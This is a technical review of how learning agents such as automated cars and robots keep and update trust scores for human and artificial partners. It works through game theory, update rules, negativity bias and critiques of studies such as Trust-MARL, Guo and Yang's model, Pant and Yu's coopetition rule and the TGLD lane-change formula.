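# Trust as a changing variable in cooperation between learning agents and people

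## Trust, cooperation and mixed groups of people and learning agents

Some software agents keep a trust score for each partner, usually between 0 and 1. The score rises when the partner acts helpfully or reliably and falls when the partner doesn't. The agent uses it to decide how much to cooperate, such as whether to hand over a job, follow an instruction, or give way. The party that trusts is the trustor, and the party it trusts is the trustee. Researchers have mostly tried the idea in mixed settings, where learning agents and people act at the same time in a shared task or space. Most examples come from road traffic and robots working next to people.

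### A car on a ramp

An automated car joining a highway full of human drivers has to find a gap before the ramp lane ends. Whether there is one depends partly on the driver coming up behind, who can ease off or close the gap. In *Trust-MARL*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated this merge on ten kilometres of two-lane highway with one ramp and between 300 and 900 vehicles an hour.

The automated cars in that simulation learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a number attached to each try. At every time step the car receives a description of its situation and picks an action: keep lane, change left or change right, plus some amount of acceleration or braking. It then gets back a number, the reward. In the self-interested part of the reward that Pan and colleagues used, a car loses points for following less than four metres behind the vehicle ahead, for jerky changes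 in acceleration, and for straying from a desired speed of 30 metres per second. The rule that turns situations into actions is the policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over time,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At the value of 0.95 in this simulation, a reward twenty steps away is worth a bit over a third of the same reward now.

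The car can learn without examples of good driving, but it needs a lot of practice. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, put the need at millions of interactions. No one will let an untrained car practice merging on a real highway that often, which is one reason so much of the evidence about trust scores comes from simulation.

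The situation is also only partially observable to the car. It observes the positions and speeds of vehicles within 100 metres, and the local density and average speed of traffic, but not what the driver behind intends to do. If it could observe whether the driver will yield, it could plan around that and would have little use for a trust score. The score stands in for this missing information, which the car has to estimate from the driver's behaviour.

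When several learning cars share a road, the problem becomes multi-agent reinforcement learning. Each car's best policy depends on what the others do, and the others are changing their policies too, so each car learns in an environment that keeps shifting. Rahmani and colleagues describe the usual remedy, in which a central evaluator has access to every car's actions and the full state of the road during training. Afterwards, each car drives using only its own observations.

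A human driver can't go through that central training and may be learning as well. In *Towards Computational Models for Reinforcement Learning in Human-AI teams*, Frattolillo, Brandizzi and colleagues distinguish work in which people only teach the agent, through rewards or corrections, from work in which people and agents learn side by side. Most of the literature they reviewed was about teaching. The merge belongs in the second group, since the driver behind isn't there to teach the agent.

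### Why it helps to meet again

Game theorists have long asked why self-interested players cooperate. Their standard puzzle is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker added the prison story and the name, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets the reward $R$, and if both defect, each gets the punishment $P$. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff $T$ and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff $S$. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when $T > R > P > S$. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so two selfish players both defect and get $P$, although both would have preferred $R$.

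Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the partner cooperates until the first betrayal and never again afterwards. Cooperating throughout is worth $3/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ now measures how much the next round matters compared with this one. Defecting is worth 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, or $5 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$ in total. Cooperation is at least as good as defection once $\gamma$ reaches one half. In general, $\gamma$ must be at least $(T-R)/(T-P)$, so future rounds must matter more when the temptation to defect is larger.

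In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments in which programs played the repeated game. The best known winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. LessWrong's *prisoners dilemma* reports that some variant of it has won almost every such tournament. But its strictness has drawbacks, and Player's *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat* discusses a generous version that forgives more readily.

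Tit for tat depends only on the partner's last move. A trust score can be thought of as the same mechanism with a longer memory, in which one bad move lowers the score without erasing the effect of earlier moves. The update rate is how far a single observation moves the score. At the highest possible rate, only the latest move counts, so an agent that cooperates whenever the score is high enough is playing tit for tat.

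This argument is harder to apply to the highway because two drivers who meet at a ramp will probably never meet again. Pan and colleagues still treat each encounter as a repeated two-player game, so the repetition has to come from successive moments of the same merge. That leaves little time to build a record. The drivers can also see that the last round comes where the lane ends, and a known last round undermines the selfish case for cooperating. A selfish player does better by defecting in the last round, therefore also in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

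People cooperate in such situations more than the argument implies. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, ran what economists now call the trust game. Two anonymous strangers start with 10 dollars each. The first can send any part of that to the second, the experimenters triple it, and the second can return any amount. A purely selfish second player would keep everything, so a first player who expects selfishness would send nothing. But 30 of 32 first players sent money, 5.16 dollars on average, according to Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021). The design ruled out reputation, contracts and punishment as reasons to send money.

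Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, point out that the senders lost money on average, in that experiment and in many later ones. So human trust must involve more than a forecast of the return, whereas an agent's trust score is normally little more than a forecast. The merge resembles this game more than the prisoner's dilemma, because the car moves first by committing itself to a gap, and the driver behind then decides whether to keep it open.

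### Three things called trust

Much of the later work on people and machines borrows its definition of trust from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person. Trust requires this vulnerability, so a car that only ever merges onto an empty road isn't trusting anyone.

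Lee and See distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Workload, self-confidence or lack of time can keep a person's reliance from matching their trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it's worth. The definition they considered the most widely used, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to an intention. These distinctions matter when an agent has to infer a person's trust, because it can usually observe only her behaviour.

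Trust is calibrated when it matches what the trustee can do. People who trust a system more than its capability warrants fail to step in when they should. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads people to reject useful systems, as some paper-mill operators did with their automated controllers.

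Lee and See had in mind a person trusting a machine. Once the machine keeps a score of its own, there are two directions of trust and also a guess about one of them, and researchers use the same word for all three:

- **The agent's trust in the person** is the score the car keeps about the driver behind it. How likely is she to leave room?
- **The person's trust in the agent** is that driver's own attitude to the automated car. It is in her head, and the car has no access to it.
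- **The agent's estimate of the person's trust** is what the car can compute instead, from her braking, from its own record of good and bad performance, or in a laboratory from her answers to a questionnaire. It can be wrong.

The car's score for the driver can easily differ from her trust in the car. Suppose she leaves a wide gap because the automated car makes her nervous. Her score should go up because she reliably makes room, but her trust in the car is low. A car that treated the wide gap as a sign of trust would be wrong, and might cut in more sharply the next time.

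The field's terms do not always separate a person's trust in a robot from the robot's estimate of that trust. In *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) call a robot's trust in others "artificial trust" and use "natural trust" for others' trust in the robot as the robot models it.

A trust score is specific to a task as well as to a pair. Vinanzi and colleagues give the example of a service robot helping someone set a table. If the person keeps dropping dishes, the robot can take over the dishes and leave that person the cutlery. Frattolillo and colleagues include the task in their general form for an agent's trust, along with the trustor and trustee. The inputs are the trustor's observation, the trustee's action and the immediate reward, and optionally beliefs and messages.

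### Static or changing, alike or mixed

Trust is static if the trustor fixes it before the interaction and leaves it there. Changing trust rises or falls as evidence comes in. This distinction doesn't depend on how often trust is measured. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, complain that most earlier studies took a "snapshot", typically a questionnaire at the end of an experiment. A snapshot doesn't show whether trust is changing, because two people can give the same answer while one is gaining confidence and the other is losing it.

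In a homogeneous population, all members follow the same kind of policy. A method can assume this even when it isn't true. Pan and colleagues say that earlier trust methods often treated trust as static or as changing linearly, and were mostly limited to homogeneous groups. Their own simulation mixes automated cars with "human-driven" ones.

Those human drivers are simulated with formulas, however. One standard rule sets each driver's acceleration from speed and distance to the car in front, and another triggers a lane change when the gain is large enough and the car behind won't have to brake too hard. Rahmani and colleagues judge that such rules capture overall traffic patterns but are poor at reproducing how much individual drivers vary and adapt. A "mixed" test can therefore involve only two kinds of software, which makes it much easier than a test on a road with people.

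### Where the idea came from

Software trust scores date from about 1994, when Stephen Marsh's doctoral thesis gave artificial agents a numerical trust value for each acquaintance and a threshold that value had to reach before they cooperated. Meanwhile, psychologists were tracking how human operators' trust in machines changed over time. Lee and Moray's time-series model calculated trust at each moment from the previous trust value, task performance and faults. Later researchers tried to infer a person's trust without asking them. Guo and Yang describe attempts that used brain signals, skin response and eye tracking, as well as a probabilistic model by Xu and Dudek that used the machine's performance and the person's behaviour.

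One of these lines of research was about agents that trust, and the other was about people who trust. Recent work in multi-agent reinforcement learning continues the first, but the trust score now affects what an agent learns to do. For example, Pan and colleagues use the score to set how much other cars' rewards count toward a car's own reward.

The best count of studies by direction of trust comes from Vinanzi and colleagues, who searched three databases for work published from 2013 to 2023. They narrowed 1,916 results to 101 papers, each with a mathematical model of trust and an experiment to test it. In 51 of these papers, the robot only models someone else's trust in it. In another 40, the robot only models its own trust in others, and the remaining ten model both directions. Of the 50 papers in which a robot trusts others, 40 have it trust people and 12 have it trust other robots, including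 two that do both. Seventeen of the 40 papers in which robots trust people use the person's task performance to calculate the trust score.

A decent number of papers study the agent's trust in the person, but few of them are about driving. All seven papers that used an autonomous vehicle as their platform made the vehicle the trustee, and Vinanzi and colleagues call the lack of vehicles as trustors a gap. The gap is a little narrower than that, because they list three driving papers with an unspecified agent as trustor under another heading. Only one of the seven, by Hsieh and colleagues, measured people's trust during a drive on a real road, in a Tesla.

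Of the 101 papers, 55 tested their models only in simulation, 30 only with physical robots, and the rest online or in a combination of settings. Most compared a system with and without trust in a set-up the researchers had designed themselves, so the gains are hard to compare across papers.

The search required the word "human" and stopped at the end of 2023, and both limits probably make research on trust among artificial agents and in multi-agent learning look rarer than it now is. Even so, ten papers using reinforcement learning and two built on game theory are few for a subject with so many of its roots in repeated games.

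## How past interactions update a trust score

An agent's update rule is the formula that computes a new trust score from the old score and the latest observation of a partner. It determines how much of the partner's past the score reflects. Here $T$ is the old score, $T'$ is the new one, and $\delta$ is the observation, which is 1 for a good act and 0 for a bad one. Deciding what counts as a good act is a separate problem, so we assume for now that the agent can tell.

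### Averaging and counting

The simplest rule is an exponentially weighted average:

$$T' = (1-\alpha)\,T + \alpha\,\delta$$

With each new observation, the score moves a fraction $\alpha$ (the update rate) of the distance from its old value to that observation. An act from $k$ steps ago has a weight of $\alpha(1-\alpha)^k$, so its influence fades gradually.

The main alternative is for the agent to count its partner's good acts, $a$, and bad acts, $b$, and use $a/(a+b)$ as the trust score. The two counts define a Beta distribution, which gives a probability to each range of reliabilities the partner might have, and the score is its mean. An agent that starts with $a = b = 1$, written Beta(1,1), initially treats every reliability as equally likely and has a score of 0.5.

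Suppose a partner does three good things, then a bad one, then another good one. Starting from 0.5, the scores run as follows:

| Rule | Good | Good | Good | Bad | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, $\alpha = 0.6$ | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Average, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Count from Beta(1,1) | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

With a cooperation threshold of 0.5, the agent with the fast average would stop cooperating after the bad act, even though the partner's record had been perfect until then. The agent with the slow average would keep cooperating, but its trust had also risen only slightly after three good acts in a row.

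Choosing $\alpha$ involves a trade-off between speed and noise, and no single value is best for every partner. If a partner acts well 90% of the time, at random, and never changes, the fast average fluctuates around 0.9 with a standard deviation of about 0.20, and the slow one with a standard deviation of about 0.07. (For a partner with reliability $r$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{r(1-r)\,\alpha/(2-\alpha)}$.) If a partner with a long perfect record suddenly starts acting badly every time, the fast average falls below 0.5 after one bad act, while the slow one takes seven.

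In short encounters, the score can also depend heavily on its starting value. After five acts, the initial 0.5 still has 59% of the weight in the score at $\alpha = 0.1$, against 1% at $\alpha = 0.6$ and 29% for the count. With a slow average, a car that gets only a handful of useful observations during a merge would act mostly on what its designers assumed about drivers in general.

Counting looks like a good compromise in the table, and for a partner who never changes it is better than that. With one unit added per act, the count is really an average whose update rate shrinks:

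$$T' = T + \frac{\delta - T}{a+b+1}$$

The update rate is 1/3 for the first act, 1/7 for the fifth and 1/103 for the hundred-and-first, so each new act counts for less as evidence builds up. The totals also show how much evidence the agent has, which a plain average doesn't. Totals of 5 and 2 give the same score as totals of 500 and 200, but the standard deviation of the distribution is 0.16 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

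The shrinking rate becomes a problem once the partner changes. After 100 good acts, it takes 100 bad ones to bring the count-based score down to 0.5, compared with seven for the slow average. A partner could build a good record and then exploit it for a long time. The score would also become outdated if a person got tired or learned a new way of doing the task.

The usual fix is forgetting, in which the agent multiplies both totals by a number slightly below 1 before adding each new act. With a factor of 0.9, the combined total levels off at 10, and from then on the update is identical to an average with $\alpha = 0.1$. The score therefore adjusts quickly at first and at a steady rate later, but someone still has to choose that rate, and the right choice depends on how often partners change.

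### When bad acts count for more

None of these rules treats good and bad acts differently. People often seem to give bad experiences more weight, a tendency researchers call negativity bias.

Some of what looks like negativity bias comes from the arithmetic of averaging. At a score of 0.9, an average with $\alpha = 0.1$ falls by 0.09 after a bad act and rises by 0.01 after a good one. The fall is larger even though the rule uses the same rate for both, because 0.9 is farther from 0 than from 1. So when trust in a mostly reliable partner drops quickly and recovers slowly, this doesn't by itself show that the trustor gives bad acts extra weight. To show that, researchers have to fit a rule with separate rates for good and bad acts and compare the rates.

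Guo and Yang do this with a Beta count that has two gains. A success adds $w_s$ to the good total, and a failure adds $w_f$ to the bad total. The long-run value of this score is easy to derive. After $n$ tasks, a partner with reliability $r$ has succeeded about $rn$ times and failed about $(1-r)n$ times. If the totals started at $a_0$ and $b_0$, the score is then

$$\frac{a_0 + rn\,w_s}{a_0 + b_0 + rn\,w_s + (1-r)n\,w_f}$$

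As $n$ grows, the starting totals stop mattering and $n$ cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s + (1-r)\,w_f}$$

If the gains are equal, this is $r$, and trust is calibrated. If failures have the larger gain, trust stabilises below the partner's true reliability. Guo and Yang illustrate their model with $w_s = 20$ and $w_f = 50$. With those gains, trust in a partner who is 90% reliable settles at $18/(18+5)$, or 0.78. It settles at 0.62 for a partner who is 80% reliable and at 0.48 for one who is 70% reliable. An agent with a threshold of 0.5 would eventually refuse to work with the 70% reliable partner, and more experience would make it more certain of its low estimate.

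Whether this is a flaw depends on what the score is for. If the agent is estimating a person's trust in it, the rule should reproduce her wariness, even if that wariness is unfair to the agent. If the score is the agent's own trust in a person, it should predict what she will do, and 0.78 is too low for someone who is 90% reliable. A failed merge is worse than a missed gap, so the agent has reason to be cautious, but it can be just as cautious with an accurate score and a higher threshold as with a lower score. Raising the threshold seems the better design, because designers can adjust it to the consequences of failure in each task without distorting the record of how the person behaves.

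An average with two rates behaves the same way. Suppose the score $T$ rises by $u(1-T)$ after a good act and falls by $dT$ after a bad one. If a fraction $r$ of acts are good, the long-run mean is $ru/(ru+(1-r)d)$, the same form as before. With $u = 0.1$ and $d = 0.3$, a partner who is 90% reliable averages 0.75. At that level a good act adds 0.025 and a bad one removes 0.225, so nine good acts offset one bad one. The harm from the bias therefore depends on how often bad acts happen. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) includes this among its theoretical propositions, and adds that the harm also depends on whether the robot can repair trust, for example by explaining itself.

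Studies differ on how common the bias is. Guo and Yang found $w_f > w_s$ for most of their participants. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fitted individual models to people supervising an autonomous robotic system, in a study with 51 participants. It classed 59.2% as "ambivalent" (roughly symmetric in their response to good and bad performance), 32.6% as pessimistic and 8.2% as optimistic.

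The bias may also depend on the situation. *Learning to Trust* (2026) studied people learning how much to believe an AI's stated confidence. When the AI was overconfident, the fitted update rate for baseline trust was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a correct one. In another condition, the rate was higher after correct answers, at 0.51. The paper's explanation is that people learn more from the outcome that is more informative about how well the AI's confidence matches its accuracy. If that is right, a fixed ratio between the two rates is a simplification even for a single person.

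### How well the rules match people

The oldest of these rules with numbers from real people is Lee and Moray's model from 1992. Their participants ran a simulated process-control plant and rated their trust in it from 1 to 10. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, restate the fitted equation, which comes to

$$T_t = 0.570\,T_{t-1} - 0.740\,F_t + 0.296\,F_{t-1} + 0.062\,P_t - 0.013\,P_{t-1}$$

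Here $P$ is the performance of the operator and plant together, from 0 to 100, and $F$ is a code from 1 to 4 for how far a faulty control is off its setting, from 15% to 35%. The equation is autoregressive, meaning it predicts trust partly from its own previous value. The coefficient 0.570 corresponds to $1-\alpha$ in the running average, so this rule updates trust fairly quickly.

If a fault of the largest size occurs on one trial and performance doesn't change, trust drops by 2.96 points at once. On the next trial it is only 0.50 points below where it would have been, and after that the gap shrinks by 43% each trial. If the fault persists, trust keeps falling until it is 4.1 points lower. Lee and Moray went back only one trial because adding earlier trials did not improve the fit. The previous trust value already reflects some of the older history, which is why a single fault still affects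 trust on later trials.

The equation has no built-in limits. If a plant had no faults and a constant performance of 100, trust in it would settle at 11.4, on a scale that ends at 10. The equation can still describe the trials Lee and Moray observed well, but an agent that ran it for long would have to cap trust at 10.

Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, provides a harder test because it examines what operators did as well as what they felt. A time-series model that combined trust with the operators' confidence in their own manual control, plus individual biases, accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in their use of three automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results. An agent that predicted reliance from a trust score alone would leave out the self-confidence and individual biases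 that contributed to this strong result.

To use the trust equation in a cockpit, Raeth and Reising replaced the single previous trial with a longer weighted history. They gave simulated experienced pilots a memory that faded gradually and inexperienced ones a memory dominated by recent events. After seven faults, the inexperienced pilot's trust had fallen to 14% of the maximum and the experienced pilot's to 19%, but the inexperienced pilot's trust returned to 90% about 17 minutes earlier. This is another example of the trade-off between speed and noise. No real pilots took part, and Raeth and Reising acknowledge that experimental data don't support their extended scale of fault sizes.

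Guo and Yang tested their two-gain model on data from 39 people, each of whom worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials. The drones flagged possible threats in images with a reliability of 70%, 80% or 90%, and participants reported their trust after every trial. For each participant, Guo and Yang used data from the other 38 to estimate plausible parameter values. They then fitted the model to that participant's first ten trust reports and every tenth report after that.

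Guo and Yang's model had a root mean square error, which penalises large misses, of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for Optimo, Xu and Dudek's probabilistic model. Guo and Yang attribute the lower error to their model's score stabilising over time. The model keeps a running count, so a failure on trial 80 moves the score much less than a failure on trial 2, and most participants' trust followed the same pattern. The two older models respond to a failure equally strongly however long the person has used the machine.

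The size of the gap may overstate the new model's advantage. To compare the three models, Guo and Yang restricted them all to the same input, the robot's record of success and failure. Optimo normally also uses the person's behaviour, such as when she steps in, so it lacked some of its usual evidence. The new model's accuracy also depended partly on regular trust reports. Its error was 0.059 with a report every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Guo and Yang don't compare it with simply repeating the person's last report, which would be hard to beat once her trust had stopped changing.

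They also sorted the participants into three types. The "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust to the drones' performance until it stabilized. The "oscillators" had trust that kept swinging, and the "disbelievers" reported very low trust almost throughout. But one of the two features used for the sorting was the model's prediction error, so an oscillator is more or less by definition someone the model predicts badly, and another model might have produced different types. The disbelievers are more convincing as a group, since their low reports are visible without any model. They also show a limit of any rule that works from performance alone, because if good performance doesn't change someone's trust, the robot's record is of little use for estimating it.

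The biggest restriction is that the drones' reliability never changed, which Guo and Yang list as a limitation. A count without forgetting should do well when reliability is constant, so the test doesn't show how well the model would work for a robot that learns.

The plain running average has had a weaker test. In *The Architecture of Trust*, Alzahrani and Ahmad (2025) used it with an update rate of 0.25, chosen from four values in pilot studies. Over four sessions, 25 people played a memory card game with advice from a small humanoid robot that was wrong about a fifth of the time. Modelled trust rose from 0.68 to 0.74, but the trust participants reported in questionnaires stayed at about 0.68. Alzahrani and Ahmad suggest that the questionnaire wasn't sensitive enough to register the change. But trust may not have changed, in which case the model was wrong. Their data fit either explanation.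 They call the correlation of 0.23 between the two scores strong, but it is probably too weak for an engineer to rely on.

People often report the same level of trust in an AI after learning whether it was right. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people decided whether to use an AI's answers, found out whether the AI was right, and then stated how likely it was to be right in future. The stated belief did not change in 67.3% of trials. The paper also compared the changes in belief with a Beta count that starts from each person's initial belief. Overall, people moved about half as far as the count (a slope of 0.494), but on the trials where they moved at all, they moved almost as far as the count (0.949).

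Few people may fit the average pattern of updating a bit too little. The average combines many reports that don't change with a smaller number that make roughly full-sized jumps. An unchanged report doesn't have to mean that the person ignored the feedback. Someone who is 70% sure of the AI, and whose belief has the weight of ten earlier observations, should go up to only 73% after one more correct answer, and many people wouldn't bother to move a slider for that. Biswas and colleagues say they can't tell a belief that stayed the same from a small change that went unreported. In either case, a smooth update rule will get the individual steps wrong for most people, even when it gets the overall drift right.

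### Rivals who also cooperate

All the rules so far let a partner earn back lost trust at the normal speed. Pant and Yu (2025), in *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition*, add a lasting penalty. Coopetition is a business term for rivals who also cooperate, such as two carmakers that share parts and still compete for buyers. In their model, the observation is a signal $s$ between −1 and 1, which is positive when the partner contributes more than expected and negative when it contributes less. Leaving out the time labels, the rule is

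$$T' = \begin{cases} T + u\,s\,(1-T)(1-R) & \text{if } s > 0 \\ T + d\,s\,T\,m & \text{if } s \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The typical rates are $u = 0.10$ for building trust and $d = 0.30$ for eroding it. Gains shrink as the score approaches 1 and losses shrink as it approaches 0, so the score can't leave the scale, although it can under Lee and Moray's rule. The factor $m$ is 1 for a trustor that doesn't depend on the partner and rises to 1.5 for one that depends on it completely.

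The new variable $R$ represents the damage to the partner's reputation. It starts at 0, jumps after a violation (to about 0.6 after a single serious one) and then fades by around 3% per period. While the damage lasts, good acts raise trust less. With full-strength signals and no dependence, the earlier history of three good acts, one bad and one good gives trust scores of 0.55, 0.60, 0.64, 0.44 and 0.47. Without the reputation damage, the last score would be 0.50.

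In Pant and Yu's model, the factor $1-R$ slows the recovery of trust without capping it, because each good act still moves trust some way towards 1 as long as $R$ is below 1. Pant and Yu call this factor a trust ceiling and argue that a damaged relationship can't return to its original state. But in their own simulations, after a severe violation and 35 periods of renewed cooperation, the median run had recovered to 111% of its earlier trust, and at least three quarters of the runs had passed 100%.

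Those simulations covered 78,125 combinations of seven parameters. Pant and Yu report that the median ratio of erosion to building was 3 to 1 and that this matches research on human trust. However, this ratio is $d/u$, the erosion rate divided by the building rate, and they chose erosion rates from 0.15 to 0.45 and building rates from 0.05 to 0.15. Those choices fixed the median at 3 before any simulation ran. The sweep shows which parameters matter (mostly these two rates), but it is not evidence that trust between real partners erodes three times as fast as it builds.

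Pant and Yu simulated a real case, the alliance between Renault and Nissan. It began in 1999 and went into crisis in November 2018 with the arrest of Carlos Ghosn, whom Renault had sent to turn Nissan around. In the simulation, trust rises from 0.5 to nearly 1, falls to 0.15 within four periods of crisis and then slowly recovers to 0.45. Pant and Yu gave the simulation 49 points out of 60: 10 of 15 for plausible trust levels, 15 of 15 for moving in the right direction in each phase, 15 of 15 for showing the expected mechanisms and 9 of 15 for the outcome.

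Nobody had measured trust between the two companies, so there were no measurements to compare the curve with. Pant and Yu used the same history to set the parameters and the level of cooperation in each phase, and then to score the result. They entered the crisis as a run of severe violations, so the rule could only lower trust, and the score awards points for that decline. It also awards points if trust erodes at least 1.5 times as fast as it builds, and they had already set erosion at three times the rate of building. The 49 points show that the rule can reproduce a known history with reasonable-looking parameters. That is worth checking, since some rules would fail, but it does not show that the rule can predict the next crisis.

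*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) later made the rule part of a public test platform with 20 simulated environments for learning agents, five of them about trust and reputation, and 126 reference algorithms. Only 16 of the algorithms learn, and 101 always cooperate at one fixed level. The platform's trust update keeps the rates of 0.10 and 0.30 but drops the $1-R$ factor, and reputation becomes a slow average of the trust score. If an agent's trust in its partner is 0.9, one full-strength violation lowers it to 0.63, and the partner then needs 13 full-strength good acts to bring it back to 0.9.

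A platform like this lets researchers compare learning methods under the same trust rule, which earlier, scattered studies did not. But the rule is part of the environment, so an algorithm that scores well has only learned to deal with partners who update their trust this way. Pant and Yu advise reading the platform's case studies, including Renault and Nissan, as "existence proofs", not as representative samples.

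## What an agent observes to judge trust in real time

The update rules so far take an observation $\delta$ as input. Sensors deliver positions, speeds, task results and perhaps a pulse, so the agent's designers have to decide what counts as a good act. That decision matters at least as much as the update rate, because averaging smooths an estimate but doesn't correct it if it measures the wrong quantity.

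### Helpful, predictable or better than expected

The most direct evidence is whether the partner's act helped the agent reach its goal. If the driver behind leaves a gap, a self-driving car can record a 1 or the change in its own reward. Either measure is close to what the agent's trust in the driver should predict. But the result also depends on things the driver doesn't control. If the lorry in front of her brakes, the gap shrinks even though she did nothing unhelpful.

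An agent can also track how often it correctly predicts what its partner will do. The sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust as a level of subjective probability that someone will perform a particular action. *Developing Targeted Communication through a Trust Factor in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Di Rienzo, Frattolillo and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a score called predictive reliability, the share of a partner's actions that the agent predicted correctly. A small neural network makes the predictions. The agent uses them as an extra input to its own decisions, and uses the score to choose which partner to communicate with.

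Di Rienzo and colleagues tried this with three software agents collecting food on a grid, and no people. One partner followed its trained policy, while the other sometimes took wrong actions at random. The learning agent gave the competent partner a much higher score and did much better when it relied on that partner.

In this test, the unpredictable partner was also the unhelpful one. On a road, however, a driver who closes the gap every time is perfectly predictable and would score 1, while a considerate driver who sometimes slows down and sometimes changes lanes to make room would score lower. The score also depends on the predictor, so the same driver would get a lower trust score from a car whose network had less training. Gambetta's definition avoids part of this problem because it concerns a particular action, such as yielding, whereas the score counts every correct prediction.

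Expectations can also enter as a baseline for performance. Obi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, do this in their expectation-confirmation model, which they base on a psychological theory of satisfaction. The core of the update is

$$T' = T + \alpha \tanh\big(\beta\,(P - E)\big)$$

where $P$ is the partner's performance, $E$ is the expected performance and $\beta$ sets how sensitive trust is to the difference. The tanh function stays between −1 and 1, so no single surprise can move trust by more than $\alpha$. In their simulation, $E$ is the robot's skill times a factor that falls from 1.2 by 0.1 for each extra level of task complexity. A robot with a skill of 0.6 should therefore reach 0.72 on the easiest task and 0.60 on a task two levels harder. If it reaches 0.66, trust falls after the easy task and rises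 after the hard one. That seems right, since an agent that ignored difficulty would penalise partners for taking on hard jobs.

However, the score tracks surprise more than reliability. If a robot performs as poorly as expected, $P - E$ is zero and its trust score stays close to the starting value of 0.7. The full model also has a decay term, but it is weakest for partners who perform consistently.

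Obi and colleagues tested the model in a simulated search and rescue mission in which the humans were simulated too. With ten humans and ten robots, it completed every task, compared with 60% to 64% for five other trust models and a version without trust. It also had the highest collision rate, at 42.8, compared with about 13.6 for the next highest. The completion rate can't be attributed to the expectation rule alone, because the model also raised agents' skill after each success and let them leave tasks to better-suited teammates. The average completion time of 0.32 seconds is also odd, because the simulation's time step was one second.

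*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* uses a similar baseline. Its participants supervised simulated robots searching for survivors. It measured performance as the recent rate of finding survivors minus half the average rate since the start, so a steady pace counted as good. The best window for the recent rate was 30 seconds when one model covered everyone, and 90 or 120 seconds for groups of similar people. The paper doesn't compare this measure with plain performance, so it isn't evidence that people judge robots against expectations.

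### How the TGLD system calculates trust

*TGLD* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a lane-changing system for the same kind of highway merge that the group studied in its reinforcement-learning work. The system computes a trust score from a few seconds of driving, and is an example of how easily a formula can measure something other than trust.

The automated car observes the acceleration of the human driver it has to merge in front of or behind. Pan and colleagues chose acceleration because dense traffic leaves drivers little room for other manoeuvres. They model it as an expected value plus random noise, and the car keeps re-estimating the size of the noise. An LSTM, a neural network for sequences, forecasts the driver's next accelerations one at a time, which gives the driver's future position and speed.

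Since the forecast is uncertain, the car samples many possible trajectories. A trajectory gets the label "forward" if the driver's position or speed increases by more than a threshold, and "backward" if either decreases by more than a threshold. Otherwise it gets the label "uncertain". The trust score, which starts at 0.5, is then

$$p = \hat{P}(\text{forward}) + \hat{P}(\text{backward}) = 1 - \hat{P}(\text{uncertain})$$

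Here is what the formula gives for four invented drivers, with 100 sampled trajectories each:

| Driver behind the merging car | Forward | Backward | Uncertain | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down to open a gap | 5 | 85 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Speeds up to close the gap | 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Could equally well do either | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Keeps her speed and leaves a gap open | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0.20 |

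A driver who plainly refuses to yield and one who makes room get the same high score. A driver who might do either gets a perfect score, even though the car can't predict which she'll do, because each sampled trajectory shows her clearly yielding or clearly refusing. A driver who quietly leaves enough space gets the lowest score.

Erratic driving can raise the score too. Suppose a driver's speed stays the same on average, only speed counts, and the threshold is a change of 1 metre per second in either direction. If the forecast speed change has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second, about 5% of trajectories cross the threshold. With a standard deviation of 2, about 62% do, so her trust score rises from 0.05 to 0.62 because she became harder to predict.

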